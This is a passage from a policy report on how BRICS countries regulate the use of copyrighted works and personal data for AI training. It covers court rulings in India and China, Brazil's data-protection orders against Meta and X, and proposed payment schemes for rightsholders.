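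Bansal's reading of the purpose clause would protect almost any commercial developer, since few of them show their training data to the public. His finding on harm is much narrower because it depends on ANI's lack of evidence. A publisher with good figures on lost traffic might persuade another judge. Bansal also accepted that the American four-factor test does not apply in India and cited an earlier ruling that US decisions on it have no persuasive value there. Yet he then quoted both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to support his conclusion that ChatGPT serves a different purpose from ANI's articles.

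ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* that the court took up the appeal on 15 September. The trial is also still to come, and Bansal wrote that his observations "would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit".

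The ruling also does not express a settled Indian policy. Bansal thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan contrasts this view with a paper from the government department responsible for copyright, which proposed that developers pay. Sudheendra notes in *ANI v OpenAI* that the department's paper left open whether training infringes copyright at all.

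### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. The measures do not explain when training infringes. That depends on the Copyright Law, whose list of permitted uses includes personal study and small numbers of copies for teaching or scientific research, but not text and data mining. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company that trains a model for internal use is not covered by them but must still comply with the Copyright Law.

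Chinese courts have dealt with two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its website generated pictures of the character on request. The court ordered the company to prevent such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from any training data, because the company used another firm's model rather than training its own.

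The Hangzhou case dealt more directly with training. Users of a platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to make small add-on models, which other users could run to produce new pictures. The courts held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement, and in December 2024 the appeal court upheld an award of 30,000 yuan. The judges were more tolerant of training than of the resulting pictures, suggesting that copying for training may be lawful if the developer does not aim to reproduce a work's original expression and does not unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

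Neither case decided whether a company like DeepSeek or Alibaba may copy millions of books to train a general model. In both, the rightsholder won by pointing to recognisable pictures. A novelist would have a harder task if nothing recognisable from the book appeared in a model's answers.

### Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and the UAE

Russia's Civil Code treats recording a work in a computer's memory as reproduction, except for brief technical copies that form part of a process with a lawful purpose. A dataset that a developer keeps for months is hard to fit within that exception. The code also allows individuals to copy for personal needs and writers to quote for scientific or educational purposes, but neither rule fits a company that copies whole works. Under Article 1229, the absence of a prohibition does not count as consent, so a Russian publisher does not authorise a crawler by failing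 to block it.

South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 allows fair dealing for "research or private study" and for personal or private use, which is close to the Indian wording. A South African judge could find Bansal's reasoning useful but would not have to follow it. The Copyright Amendment Bill would add a fair use clause, with an open list of purposes and factors similar to the American ones. Parliament passed the bill in February 2024. President Cyril Ramaphosa doubted that it was constitutional, partly because some of its provisions might deprive authors of property arbitrarily, and sent it to the Constitutional Court that October. The court heard the case in May 2025. The new clause has no effect unless the president signs the bill and brings it into force.

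Indonesia's Law 28 of 2014 permits substantial copying for education and research if the user names the source in full and the copying does not harm the author's reasonable interests. The naming requirement, which a historian can meet in a footnote, would require a developer using billions of web pages to publish a list of them. AI companies have generally refused to provide such lists.

The UAE's 2021 law lets a person make a single copy for personal use that is neither commercial nor professional. Its other exceptions include quotation, teaching and archives. None mentions AI training, although the country has ambitious AI developers.

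### Where the members disagree

Brazil's culture ministry and the Delhi judge, Bansal, disagree about the treaty article that contains the three-step test. The ministry holds that mining fails the test. Bansal described his own fairness questions as broadly in line with the article and decided that OpenAI had satisfied them. They differ mainly over what counts as the normal exploitation of a work. Free training takes away a market if selling licences to AI developers is a normal way to earn money from an archive, but if the relevant market is readers and subscribers, a model that does not reproduce the archive's articles may leave that market intact.

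ANI's conduct supports the first view. It had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, and it pointed out that OpenAI had already signed agreements with the Financial Times and the Associated Press. Bansal took the offer as proof that money could compensate ANI later, so ANI did not need an immediate injunction.

Members also differ in how they treat an author's silence. Under the Russian code, silence is not consent. Brazil's current act requires prior permission, but under its bill authors would in many cases have to object. In Delhi, ANI's failure to block crawlers counted against its request for an injunction, although Indian law has no formal opt-out.

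By "unauthorized AI use", then, a Brazilian official may mean most commercial training, and an Indian one perhaps only answers that reproduce an article.

### A Brazilian news site copied on servers abroad

Suppose a news site in Belém publishes an investigation, and an American company's crawler in Virginia downloads it. The site's server in Brazil sends the page, but the copy that enters the dataset is made in Virginia, where the company also trains its model. The company then sells a chatbot built on that model to Brazilians.

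Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs what happens within its borders. The Berne Convention requires the United States to protect the Brazilian article, but under American law, including fair use. On a strict view, then, Brazil's requirement of prior permission does not apply to the copy in Virginia, and the use could be authorised even though it would have been unlawful in São Paulo.

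OpenAI relied on this view in Delhi, and Bansal provisionally rejected it. He accepted that India's act does not operate abroad but described storage on American servers as the last step in a chain that begins with access to works in India. He reasoned that judging only the last step would let infringers escape Indian law by moving their servers abroad. He also thought the training was too closely connected to ChatGPT's answers to Indian users to be treated separately.

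The concern about evasion is sound, but the precedent he cites supports him less than he suggests. In that case, users of Telegram, a messaging service with servers in Singapore, were sending one another pirated course materials, so infringing copies reached people in India. In ANI's case Bansal found no infringing answers, so nothing comparable reached India. His reasoning could also subject one training run to the law of every country whose websites are in the dataset.

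OpenAI has asked the court to overturn this finding even though it won on fair dealing. In its filing of 21 November, it seeks a ruling that Indian copyright law cannot cover training abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover*, adds that OpenAI does not regard merely accessing content as an infringement, and gives the hearing date as 5 December. OpenAI has good reason to persist, because if ANI's appeal on fair dealing succeeds, OpenAI's next defence will be that it trained its models abroad.

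European rulings suggest another legal route for the site in Belém. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music, because OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. If a model contains a copy of a work, distributing or running it in Brazil could infringe copyright there, wherever the model was trained. The same month, a London judge decided that an image model that stores no copies of photographs is not an infringing copy. Getty Images, the photo agency that brought the case, had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in Britain. This route is therefore open only to publishers who can extract their own text from the model.

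A government can also regulate the sale of AI products instead of the copying done to train them. Brazil's Ministry of Culture argues that a foreign company must respect Brazilian law to offer its products in Brazil, even if it trained them where copyright offers no protection. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and its preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere.

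The Brazilian bill does not clearly resolve the problem. According to slides on the Senate's website, participants in Câmara hearings worried that rightsholders would have no claim to payment if data mining and AI development took place abroad. The Rio Times reports the technology industry's warning that the bill would push training offshore. That warning is credible only if training abroad escapes the rules, because a company would gain little by moving its servers if the rules applied to any product offered in Brazil.

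Even a favourable judgment could be hard to enforce. ANI asked the Delhi court to make OpenAI delete ANI's articles, and OpenAI replied that American law required it to preserve the training data.

### Pirated, bought and openly licensed copies

A developer that buys a novel gets a physical book or a licence to read a file, but not the right to reproduce the text. Under a strict permission rule, scanning a bought copy for training is therefore as unauthorised as downloading a pirated one, although with the pirated copy the site's operator has also infringed copyright.

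Exceptions often depend on how the work was obtained. The EU's mining exceptions require lawful access, and the Brazilian rapporteur's version protects research bodies only if they obtained the works legitimately. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but not its building of a permanent library from pirate sites. Anthropic later settled the claim over that library. In *Kadrey*, where Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, Chhabria was less strict and judged the downloads in light of their eventual purpose of training.

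In India, whether the fair dealing exception covers infringing copies depended partly on the commas in an explanation attached to the clause. The explanation protects electronic storage of works, including incidental storage of a computer program "which is not itself an infringing copy". ANI argued that these words exclude infringing copies of any work. Bansal applied them only to computer programs, so a pirated novel would not automatically fall outside the exception. But ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirate sites or bypassing a paywall, and another judge could still count piracy against a developer when deciding whether its dealing was fair.

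Open licences permit use but may attach conditions. Wikipedia's volunteers license their articles to everyone, provided that users credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. A developer that can rely on an exception does not need the licence and can disregard its conditions. Without an exception, the developer must comply, but nobody has settled what giving credit means for a model trained on millions of articles. Some licences also forbid commercial use. A university project could use a blog post under such a licence, but a company selling a chatbot could not unless an exception applied.

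Text is not openly licensed just because anyone can read it online. ANI made this argument about its own website. Bansal relied on free access in concluding that OpenAI had not obtained an infringing copy, but he did not find that such access amounted to a licence.

### Imitating a style

Copyright covers expression and not ideas, so anyone may use a general style. Brazil's act expressly excludes ideas and methods, and the court-appointed advisers in the Delhi case took the same distinction from a 1978 decision of India's Supreme Court. A songwriter may learn from João Gilberto's recordings and write a bossa nova with similar harmonies, as long as she does not copy a recognisable part of his songs.

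The same applies to a model's output. A picture in a painter's general style does not infringe her copyright unless it reproduces something specific from her paintings. The pictures in the Ultraman cases did infringe, because they reproduced the character's particular face, costume and colours, which are expression.

The training must be judged separately. If the developer copied the painter's pictures into a dataset, that copying may have been unauthorised even though every later image is lawful. Suppose instead that the developer hired illustrators to study her exhibitions and produce new pictures in a similar manner, then trained the model only on those pictures, with the illustrators' permission. The painter may lose commissions to the model, but she has no claim under ordinary copyright rules because nobody has used her work in a way that copyright controls. Chhabria's worry about a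 flooded market would not help her either, because fair use matters only when there is copying to excuse.

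## Exploitative data extraction and privacy

The BRICS leaders did not define "exploitative data extraction", and the phrase covers three different complaints: that companies collect too much personal data, take creative works without paying, and use poor countries' data to make money for firms in rich ones. These concerns go beyond copyright, which may not give a claim to a painter whose style a model imitates.

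### Three complaints in one phrase

Suppose a Brazilian pharmacy chain asks every customer for a tax number, keeps ten years of purchase records and trains a model on them to guess who is pregnant or diabetic. Its customers have a strong privacy complaint, but a list of purchases is not a creative work, and the profits stay in Brazil.

If a start-up in São Paulo copied all of a living Brazilian writer's novels without permission to train a story-writing model, then sold the model in Brazil, the writer would have a copyright complaint. But the start-up would have learned nothing private about anyone, and no foreign firm would have gained.

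A Swiss insurer might download forty years of rainfall readings published by Ethiopia's weather service, train a model on them to predict drought, and sell crop insurance to Ethiopian farmers. Copyright does not protect the readings, because they are facts, and they contain no personal information. An Ethiopian minister could still object that her country paid for the rain gauges while a foreign company profits from the data.

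These complaints need different remedies. The pharmacy should collect less data, and the start-up should get permission or pay. Ethiopia might want a fee, or free use of the insurer's model. Reuters's report uses the word "excessive", which describes only the pharmacy's case, while "exploitative" is broad enough to describe all three.

"Exploitative" has a narrower meaning in competition law, where a dominant company commits an exploitative abuse by imposing unfair terms on customers who have no real alternative. India's competition authority fined Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, 2.13 billion rupees in November 2024 for abusing its dominance. In 2021, WhatsApp had told its users to accept wider sharing of their data with other Meta companies or stop using the service. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but lifted a five-year ban on sharing the data for advertising, and the dispute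 then went to the Supreme Court. Under this approach, extracting even a modest amount of data from people who clicked "agree" can be exploitative if they could not realistically refuse. The BRICS leaders may have meant something similar, but they did not link the phrase to market power.

### Purpose, minimisation and legal basis

Nearly every BRICS member has a general data-protection law. Brazil's 2018 law, the LGPD, is the most useful guide here because the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, has applied it to AI training.

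Purpose limitation means that a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose, tell people what that purpose is, and not later use the data for an incompatible one. A dentist who takes an X-ray to treat a tooth cannot sell it to an advertiser. Data minimisation, which Brazilian lawyers call the principle of necessity, means that the company may use only the data it needs for that purpose. The LGPD requires the data to be relevant, proportionate and not excessive, so "excessive" has a legal meaning, but only in relation to a stated purpose.

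A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, which means one of the grounds listed in the law. One such ground is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if it has a lawful reason, needs the data, and does not override the person's rights. In Brazil, companies cannot rely on legitimate interest to use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life.

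Web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is hard to fit within any of these rules. Someone who posts a wedding photograph for her friends is not posting it to train an image generator, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the ways customers will use it. Minimisation gives little protection if the developer describes its purpose as building the best possible model, since more data usually helps. As for the legal basis, a developer cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, and it cannot easily rely on legitimate interest because it does not know which of the pages it scrapes reveal an illness or a religion.

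ANPD (2025) summarised 124 responses to a consultation on these problems, held between November 2024 and January 2025. Some respondents argued that large-scale training is incompatible with the necessity principle. Others replied that minimisation limits irrelevant data, not volume, and cannot require developers to use less data than a good model needs. Most accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for training but were divided on scraping. Several would allow it for public pages where people have no expectation of privacy. One respondent suggested that if AI cannot comply with data-protection law, the technology may be at fault. More than half the respondents answered for organisations that handle personal data, so the majority view partly reflects the regulated industry's. The ANPD did not endorse these views.

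Respondents raised a practical difficulty with consent too: people may withdraw it after the developer has trained the model.

India's 2023 data-protection act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer could scrape an Indian's public posts without a legal basis under the act, though such posts remain protected in Brazil. Most of the Indian act's duties were not due to take effect until May 2027, under the timetable the government set in November 2025.

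### Brazilian children in an image dataset

In June 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that developers were building AI tools with photographs of Brazilian children, without the knowledge or consent of the children or their parents (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The dataset they used was LAION-5B, according to The Paypers' *Brazil orders Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilian personal data*. LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from crawled web pages. Developers use the list to download the pictures and train image generators.

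Human Rights Watch examined entries in the dataset and found 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. Some captions or web addresses gave a child's name, and other details showed where and when the picture was taken. Many of the photographs came from family blogs or videos that few people had watched.

The group had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, and it considered 170 a likely undercount. The figure cannot be scaled up to estimate a total, because the group did not present the entries as a random sample. The group found that a widely used dataset contained photographs that parents had posted for relatives, sometimes with enough detail to identify the child. It did not show that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data exactly, a claim LAION disputed.

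LAION confirmed that the photographs were there and promised to remove them, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal pictures off the internet. That is unreasonable to expect of families who have never heard of LAION. The organisation had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, drawing on recommendations from Human Rights Watch and other groups. But deleting a link from the dataset does not remove the picture from its original website or from copies that developers have already downloaded, and it does not change models they have already trained.

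Payment would not have solved this problem. A licence fee might satisfy a professional photographer, but these parents' complaint was about privacy, and they would probably have wanted the pictures left out.

### The order against Meta

Three weeks after that report, the ANPD acted against Meta, whose platforms Facebook and Instagram are a much larger source of photographs. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train generative AI on text, images, video and sound that people had made public. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, complained to the ANPD. Idec (2024) pointed out that Europeans had received notices in the apps and by email. Meta had paused its plans in Europe after an Austrian group complained to 11 national authorities.

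On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data in this way. Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. That was about $9,000, a trivial amount for a company with 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil, so the ban mattered more than the fine.

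Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* reports that the ANPD doubted Meta could rely on legitimate interest, because public posts may reveal sensitive matters such as religion or political opinions. The ANPD also thought that people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on those posts. *Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a commentary on the decision, reports that Miriam Wimmer, the director whose reasoning the board adopted, also saw strong signs that Meta had failed to meet the purpose and necessity principles.

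The ANPD also objected that Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting Meta's privacy pages, and that they had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. It also found that Meta had not explained how the training served the best interests of children, as the LGPD requires. All these findings were provisional, since the ANPD was trying to prevent harm while its inspection continued.

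Meta maintained that its policy complied with Brazilian law and called the order a step backwards for innovation. It suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, and asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the board refused, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or showing that any were in effect. The board gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped.

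The board lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta submitted a detailed plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began. It also had to make the opt-out form easier to reach, including for people without an account. Before training, it would pseudonymise the data by replacing names and other direct identifiers, and it would guard against attempts to re-identify people. The ban remained in force for data from anyone under 18. Meta began sending the notices the following Tuesday, according to a Reuters report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users*.

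These conditions gave people better notice and an easier way to refuse, but as published they did not limit how many posts Meta could use, so an adult who ignored the email would have all her public posts included. Pseudonymisation gives only limited protection, because removing a woman's name does not hide who she is if she writes that she is the only paediatrician in a small town. People without an account are worse off, because a friend may post their picture and Meta has no address to send them a notice.

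The Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, also notes that the ANPD did not make clear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the suspension, what would happen to that data, or how Meta would keep children's data out. The ANPD left the main legal question, whether legitimate interest can justify such training, to the full inspection. That inspection was still open in 2025, when ANPD (2025) set rules for outside groups that wanted to take part. Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's organisation, had applied.

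### Cases since 2024

In December 2024 the ANPD banned the social network X from using children's data to train its AI. Human Rights Watch, reporting the ban, said that Brazilian law requires parental consent. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a company may instead rely on legitimate interest if it can show that the use is in the child's best interest.

A separate inspection concerns X's use of its users' data to train Grok, the chatbot built into the network. In January 2026 the ANPD also examined Grok's output, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. ANPD (2026) reasoned that a fabricated image of an identifiable person is personal data, so the LGPD applies to making it. It also reasoned that X had departed from the photographs' original purpose, because people had not published them to be turned into sexual images. This reasoning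 extends purpose limitation from training a model to using it, and protects people who have never had an account on X.

The largest penalty concerned data collection in general, not AI. On 25 August 2026 the ANPD fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for failures in protecting the data of children and adolescents (ANPD, 2026). The ANPD calculated that TikTok might have collected data on about 20% of Brazilian children within a year, Andrade (2026) reported in *TikTok pode ter coletado dados de 20% das crianças brasileiras*. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also agreed to a compliance plan, which the ANPD had said must include effective age checks (ANPD, *Voto de Diretor(a) Relator(a)*, 2026).

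The ANPD became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, but it is slow to reach final decisions. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that 78% of its sanction proceedings had not concluded by November 2026. Its quick interim orders have therefore mattered more to AI developers than its penalties.

Chinese authorities have applied similar principles to domestic AI companies. In May 2025 a cybersecurity centre under the police ministry named 35 apps that had collected personal data unlawfully, including two popular chatbots. It found that Zhipu's app collected more data than users had authorised, and that Moonshot's Kimi collected some data that had no direct connection with what the app does. These findings concern purpose and minimisation in collecting data from users' phones, not in scraping training data. China has been more permissive about training in at least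 one field, facial recognition, where rules in force since June 2025 do not cover using faces to develop the technology or train algorithms.

### What BRICS governments agreed about data

The data governance paragraph of the AI statement is mainly about access to data. The leaders want developing countries to have "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure access to quality data", subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, among others. A start-up in Addis Ababa that lacks training data could welcome this, but for people who don't want companies to use their posts, the paragraph only refers to whatever privacy laws their countries already have.

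In the same paragraph, BRICS leaders mention their "commitments" under the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding. Trade ministers approved this text in Brasília on 21 May 2025, and BRICS (2025) published it as an annex to their joint declaration. The ministers describe data as a strategic asset and say that developing countries should get more of the benefits of digital change. Six weeks later, in the Rio Declaration, the leaders took up the ministers' proposed framework for sharing the benefits of data.

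The ministers give no formula for the shares either, but they ask national statistical offices to work on measuring data flows and the value of data. Any formula would require these measurements.

One of the ministers' principles is that each country "retains the sovereign right to own and regulate data". Governments routinely regulate data, but state ownership of it is a stranger idea. Neither data-protection law nor copyright law treats a country as the owner of facts about its people. Read literally, the principle would let a health ministry sell patients' records. The ministers probably meant to assert control against foreign companies and governments, and elsewhere they ask members to adopt policies that ensure people's data rights. But that request is only one line long, and they do not mention data minimisation or AI.

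BRICS governments also want data to cross borders more easily, but they recognise that countries may have good reasons to keep it at home. Brazil went further in its plans for the talks, published by BRICS, and proposed studying a common data market in which members' digital platforms would exchange data. Such a market might increase data collection, though on terms that BRICS governments had negotiated.

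The ministers ask only for an exchange of experience on copyright, and it must not jeopardise "the expansion of the national data economy". For follow-up, they planned only an annual session on the data economy and temporary task forces that each year's chair may set up. The Understanding is mostly a list of subjects to discuss, although the leaders speak of "commitments".

### Knowledge that nobody owns

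Copyright is especially poor at protecting knowledge that a community has built up over generations. An Indigenous community in the Amazon, for example, may know which bark relieves a fever. No single person is the author, and the knowledge may be centuries old. If an anthropologist writes it down, she acquires copyright in her wording. A developer that licenses her book would pay her or her publisher and owe the community nothing under copyright law.

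The BRICS leaders touch on this in the AI statement, where they recognise "risks relating to misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge, heritage, and cultural values" that AI datasets do not represent well enough. Misappropriation and underrepresentation have nearly opposite remedies. Speakers of a small language may want more recordings in the datasets so that chatbots can understand them, but may also want their ceremonial songs left out altogether. Requiring the community's permission could deal with both problems, but the leaders do not propose it.

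Some members have rules that go further than copyright. Brazil's Law 13,123 of 2015 requires companies to get a community's prior informed consent before using its knowledge of plants, animals and other living things, if they can identify where the knowledge came from. Companies must also share the benefits of products based on that knowledge. But the law does not cover songs, stories or designs, and it is easier to apply to a cosmetic with one plant extract than to a model trained on billions of pages.

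India has recorded several hundred thousand traditional medical formulations in a digital library since 2001. Patent examiners use it to reject applications for remedies that are already known. The government long limited access largely to patent offices and only approved opening the library to other users in 2022. A full public database would stop some companies from patenting old remedies, but it would also give AI developers a well-organised dataset to copy.

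### Data colonialism

The broadest version of the complaint compares data extraction with colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that technology companies treat ordinary life as a raw material that is theirs to take, as European colonisers treated land and labour. In their account, the companies process the data and sell the results back to the people it came from, who come to depend on them. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service with the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud before taking people's land. It was in Spanish, which those people could not understand.

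BRICS politicians can use this argument against American firms, but it only partly suits their purposes. Couldry and Mejias think companies appropriate data from people everywhere, including in rich countries, and they count China as a centre of data colonialism alongside the United States. A state-owned data industry in a BRICS country could appropriate its own citizens' data in the same way.

The main objection to comparing data collection with colonial extraction is that data can be copied without being used up. Spain removed silver from Potosí when it shipped it away, but Ethiopia's weather service still has its rainfall readings after a Swiss insurer copies them. Economists call such goods nonrival. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), argue that society can gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, and that companies may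 cause losses by hoarding it. If so, a country that blocks copying may waste a resource it could have shared without loss. Critics also object that the comparison trivialises slavery and mass killing, which have no equivalent in data collection.

The reply is that the weather service still has the readings but has lost income and bargaining power. If the insurer would have paid $200,000 a year for access, that money could have maintained the gauges. Before the copying, the service could have refused access or asked for free use of the drought model in return. Afterwards, it has little left to offer, at least from the old readings, and the insurer can pass its copy to others.

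This reply is persuasive only if the insurer would have paid. If it could have used free satellite measurements instead, the service has lost little. Nonrivalry also does not mean that everyone benefits equally, because an Ethiopian company may copy the same readings but lack the computers and engineers to build a model. The objection therefore counters the claim that foreign firms deplete a country's data, but it does not settle who should get the profits or address the harm to the pharmacy's customers, who lose more privacy with each copy.

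### Governments that collect data themselves

BRICS governments are poorly placed to complain about excessive data collection, because some of them gather personal data on a large scale themselves. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China, and found that it recorded details as minor as unusual household electricity use. India holds fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people for its Aadhaar identity scheme, and its data-protection act lets the government exempt state bodies. A Russian law in force since September 2025 allows the digital ministry to require companies to hand over anonymised personal data for a state system.

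The governments reply that they need such data for security or public services. China has defended its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and India credits Aadhaar with getting welfare payments to the right people. Supporters of digital sovereignty add that a state is answerable to its own citizens and courts, while a foreign company may be beyond the reach of both. India offers some support for this. In 2018 its Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a provision that had let private companies use it to check identity. The argument is much weaker in China and Russia, where citizens have few independent means of challenging the security services. Government surveillance does not make a company's scraping acceptable, but it gives citizens reason to doubt that they would be safer if the state held the data.

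A recent case in Brazil tests whether a regulator can restrain public authorities. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the ANPD investigated facial recognition in the public schools of Paraná, a southern state, and found five irregularities. The state government lacked an adequate legal basis, had not shown that its systems were secure, and could not prove that the technology brought any benefit. Its education department also obstructed the inspection. Paraná may face sanctions, but the ANPD, which fined TikTok, cannot fine a public body under the LGPD.

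## How fair payment could work

The BRICS leaders allowed for "fair remuneration mechanisms" in their AI statement but did not describe any. Governments can choose between individual licences, collective licences, statutory licences and levies on AI revenue, or combine them. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that relies on negotiated licences, and a committee set up by India's industry department has proposed a statutory licence with fees charged on AI revenue, as a levy would be. Both countries would also need a way to find out whose works a developer has used.

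### Four ways to pay

| Mechanism | Who may refuse | Who sets the price | Who collects | Who is usually left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Either side | The two sides | The rightsholder | Owners too small to be worth a contract |
| Collective licence | The collecting society, and often members who withdraw | The society and the developer | The society | Non-members, and fields without a society |
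| Statutory licence | No rightsholder | A public body or court | Usually a society | Owners whom nobody can identify |
| Levy on AI revenue | Nobody | The legislature or a public body | A tax office or a society | Anyone outside the rules for sharing the money |

An individual licence is an ordinary contract. The developer finds the owner, and they agree on the works, the permitted uses, the period and the price. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some authors to license their older non-fiction books to a technology company. The deal paid $5,000 a book for three years, split equally between author and publisher, and authors could decline.

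Contracts suit large archives better than scattered works. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the Indian committee's working paper, estimates that the internet may contain works by a billion owners. If each contract cost $50 in staff time, a developer would never license a blog post worth ten cents to it, even if the blogger were willing. The committee also feared that individual licences would protect established developers, which already hold scraped data, from competition by newcomers, which would have to negotiate for theirs.

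A collecting society reduces the number of contracts needed. Songwriters authorise the society to license their songs, a developer buys one licence for the whole catalogue, and the society shares out the money after deducting its costs. The Swedish music society Stim launched a licence of this kind for AI training in September 2025. Some countries allow extended collective licensing, which lets a society also license the works of non-members unless they withdraw. The US Copyright Office has suggested this as a fallback for AI training and prefers it to a compulsory licence, because royalty rates fixed by government are hard to undo.

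The Indian committee had two objections to collective licensing. A society that controls most of a country's music can demand a very high price, and a developer whose model handles text, pictures and sound would have to bargain with several societies. Coverage in India is also incomplete, because the country's four registered copyright societies are for sound recordings, films, music and drama, so a photographer has none to join.

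Under a statutory licence, the developer uses the work and pays the official rate, and the owner can challenge the rate but not the use. Radio is a familiar example. DPIIT cites an Indian case in which FM stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. The committee admits that setting rates for Indian broadcasting takes years.

A levy can be charged without showing that a developer used a particular work. Germany, for instance, charges makers and importers of copiers, phones and other devices because people use them to copy protected works at home, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a similar charge on AI systems that can produce literary and artistic works, with the money going to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies. A levy is simple to collect,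 but a developer that had already licensed all its training material would pay twice unless it could deduct the licence fees.

### The payment articles in Brazil's bill

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 would give rightsholders a claim to payment and leave the amount to negotiation. Under Article 65, an "AI agent", meaning a company that develops, distributes or deploys AI, would have to pay the owners of protected content it uses to mine data or to train or develop an AI system. A firm that only resells a finished chatbot should owe nothing, because it has not used protected content in these ways.

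Congresso em Foco reports that the Senate rapporteur's version of the bill tied payment to systems offered commercially. BMA, a Brazilian law firm, likewise describes the approved bill as requiring payment for commercial uses. A university that qualified for the research exception would therefore probably not have to pay.

BMA also points out that the developer must pay even if the owner never gave permission, so the developer would still owe money to a poet who has not opted out.

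The bill does not set rates. Article 65 requires that owners have a real opportunity to negotiate, either directly or through a collecting society, and lets them license their works for free. Payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account factors such as the AI company's size and how far its outputs compete with the works it used. A start-up could therefore pay less than Google for the same songbook, and a company whose AI generates songs could pay more than one that uses the lyrics to train a spelling checker.

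These criteria would help a judge compare two offers, but they do not set an amount. Large publishers can bargain over the amount, and musicians can act through their societies, which already collect payment for public performances through a central office, ECAD. Photographers and most writers have no organisation with similar reach. The bill gives them a right to negotiate collectively, but someone would first have to set up an organisation to do so.

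The bill's rule on foreigners is unusually restrictive. It requires payment only to Brazilian rightsholders, foreigners who live in Brazil, and people who live in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. It forbids collecting for anyone else. A novelist in Chicago would get nothing under Article 65 unless American law gave Brazilian novelists a comparable right. An Indian novelist would be in the same position today but might qualify if India adopted its committee's proposal.

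Supporters of reciprocity can argue that it gives other governments a reason to pay Brazilian authors and keeps Brazilian money from going mainly to foreign entertainment companies. But the Berne Convention generally requires its members to treat foreign authors like their own, with a few exceptions. Brazil would have to argue that a right to payment for AI training falls outside that obligation, and that argument is untested.

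Reciprocity could also work against the authors it favours. If developers had to pay for Brazilian novels but not American ones under Article 65, they would have a reason to use fewer Brazilian ones. The effect might be small, because a company that wants to sell a chatbot in Brazil needs good Brazilian Portuguese. It would be larger for works that are easier to replace, such as stock photographs or background music. Using fewer Brazilian works would conflict with the BRICS culture ministers' aim of having their countries' cultures represented in training data.

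The bill is not yet law. The Senate sent the text to the Câmara dos Deputados on 17 March 2025, three months after the vote, according to the Senado Federal's official record. On 3 August 2026 the Congress's advisory council on the media debated the bill, including payment to journalists and other content producers (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026).

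### India's mandatory licence

The Indian committee began work in April 2025 and published its proposal that December. In its consultations, most technology companies wanted an exception that would let them train on any protected work without paying, while every content industry representative wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected both and recommended a third option that neither side had requested.

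It proposes that Parliament amend the Copyright Act to give developers a licence to train on every work they have lawful access to, and owners could not withhold their works. A developer would still have to pay for a newspaper subscription before training on articles behind the paywall, and could not break technical locks.

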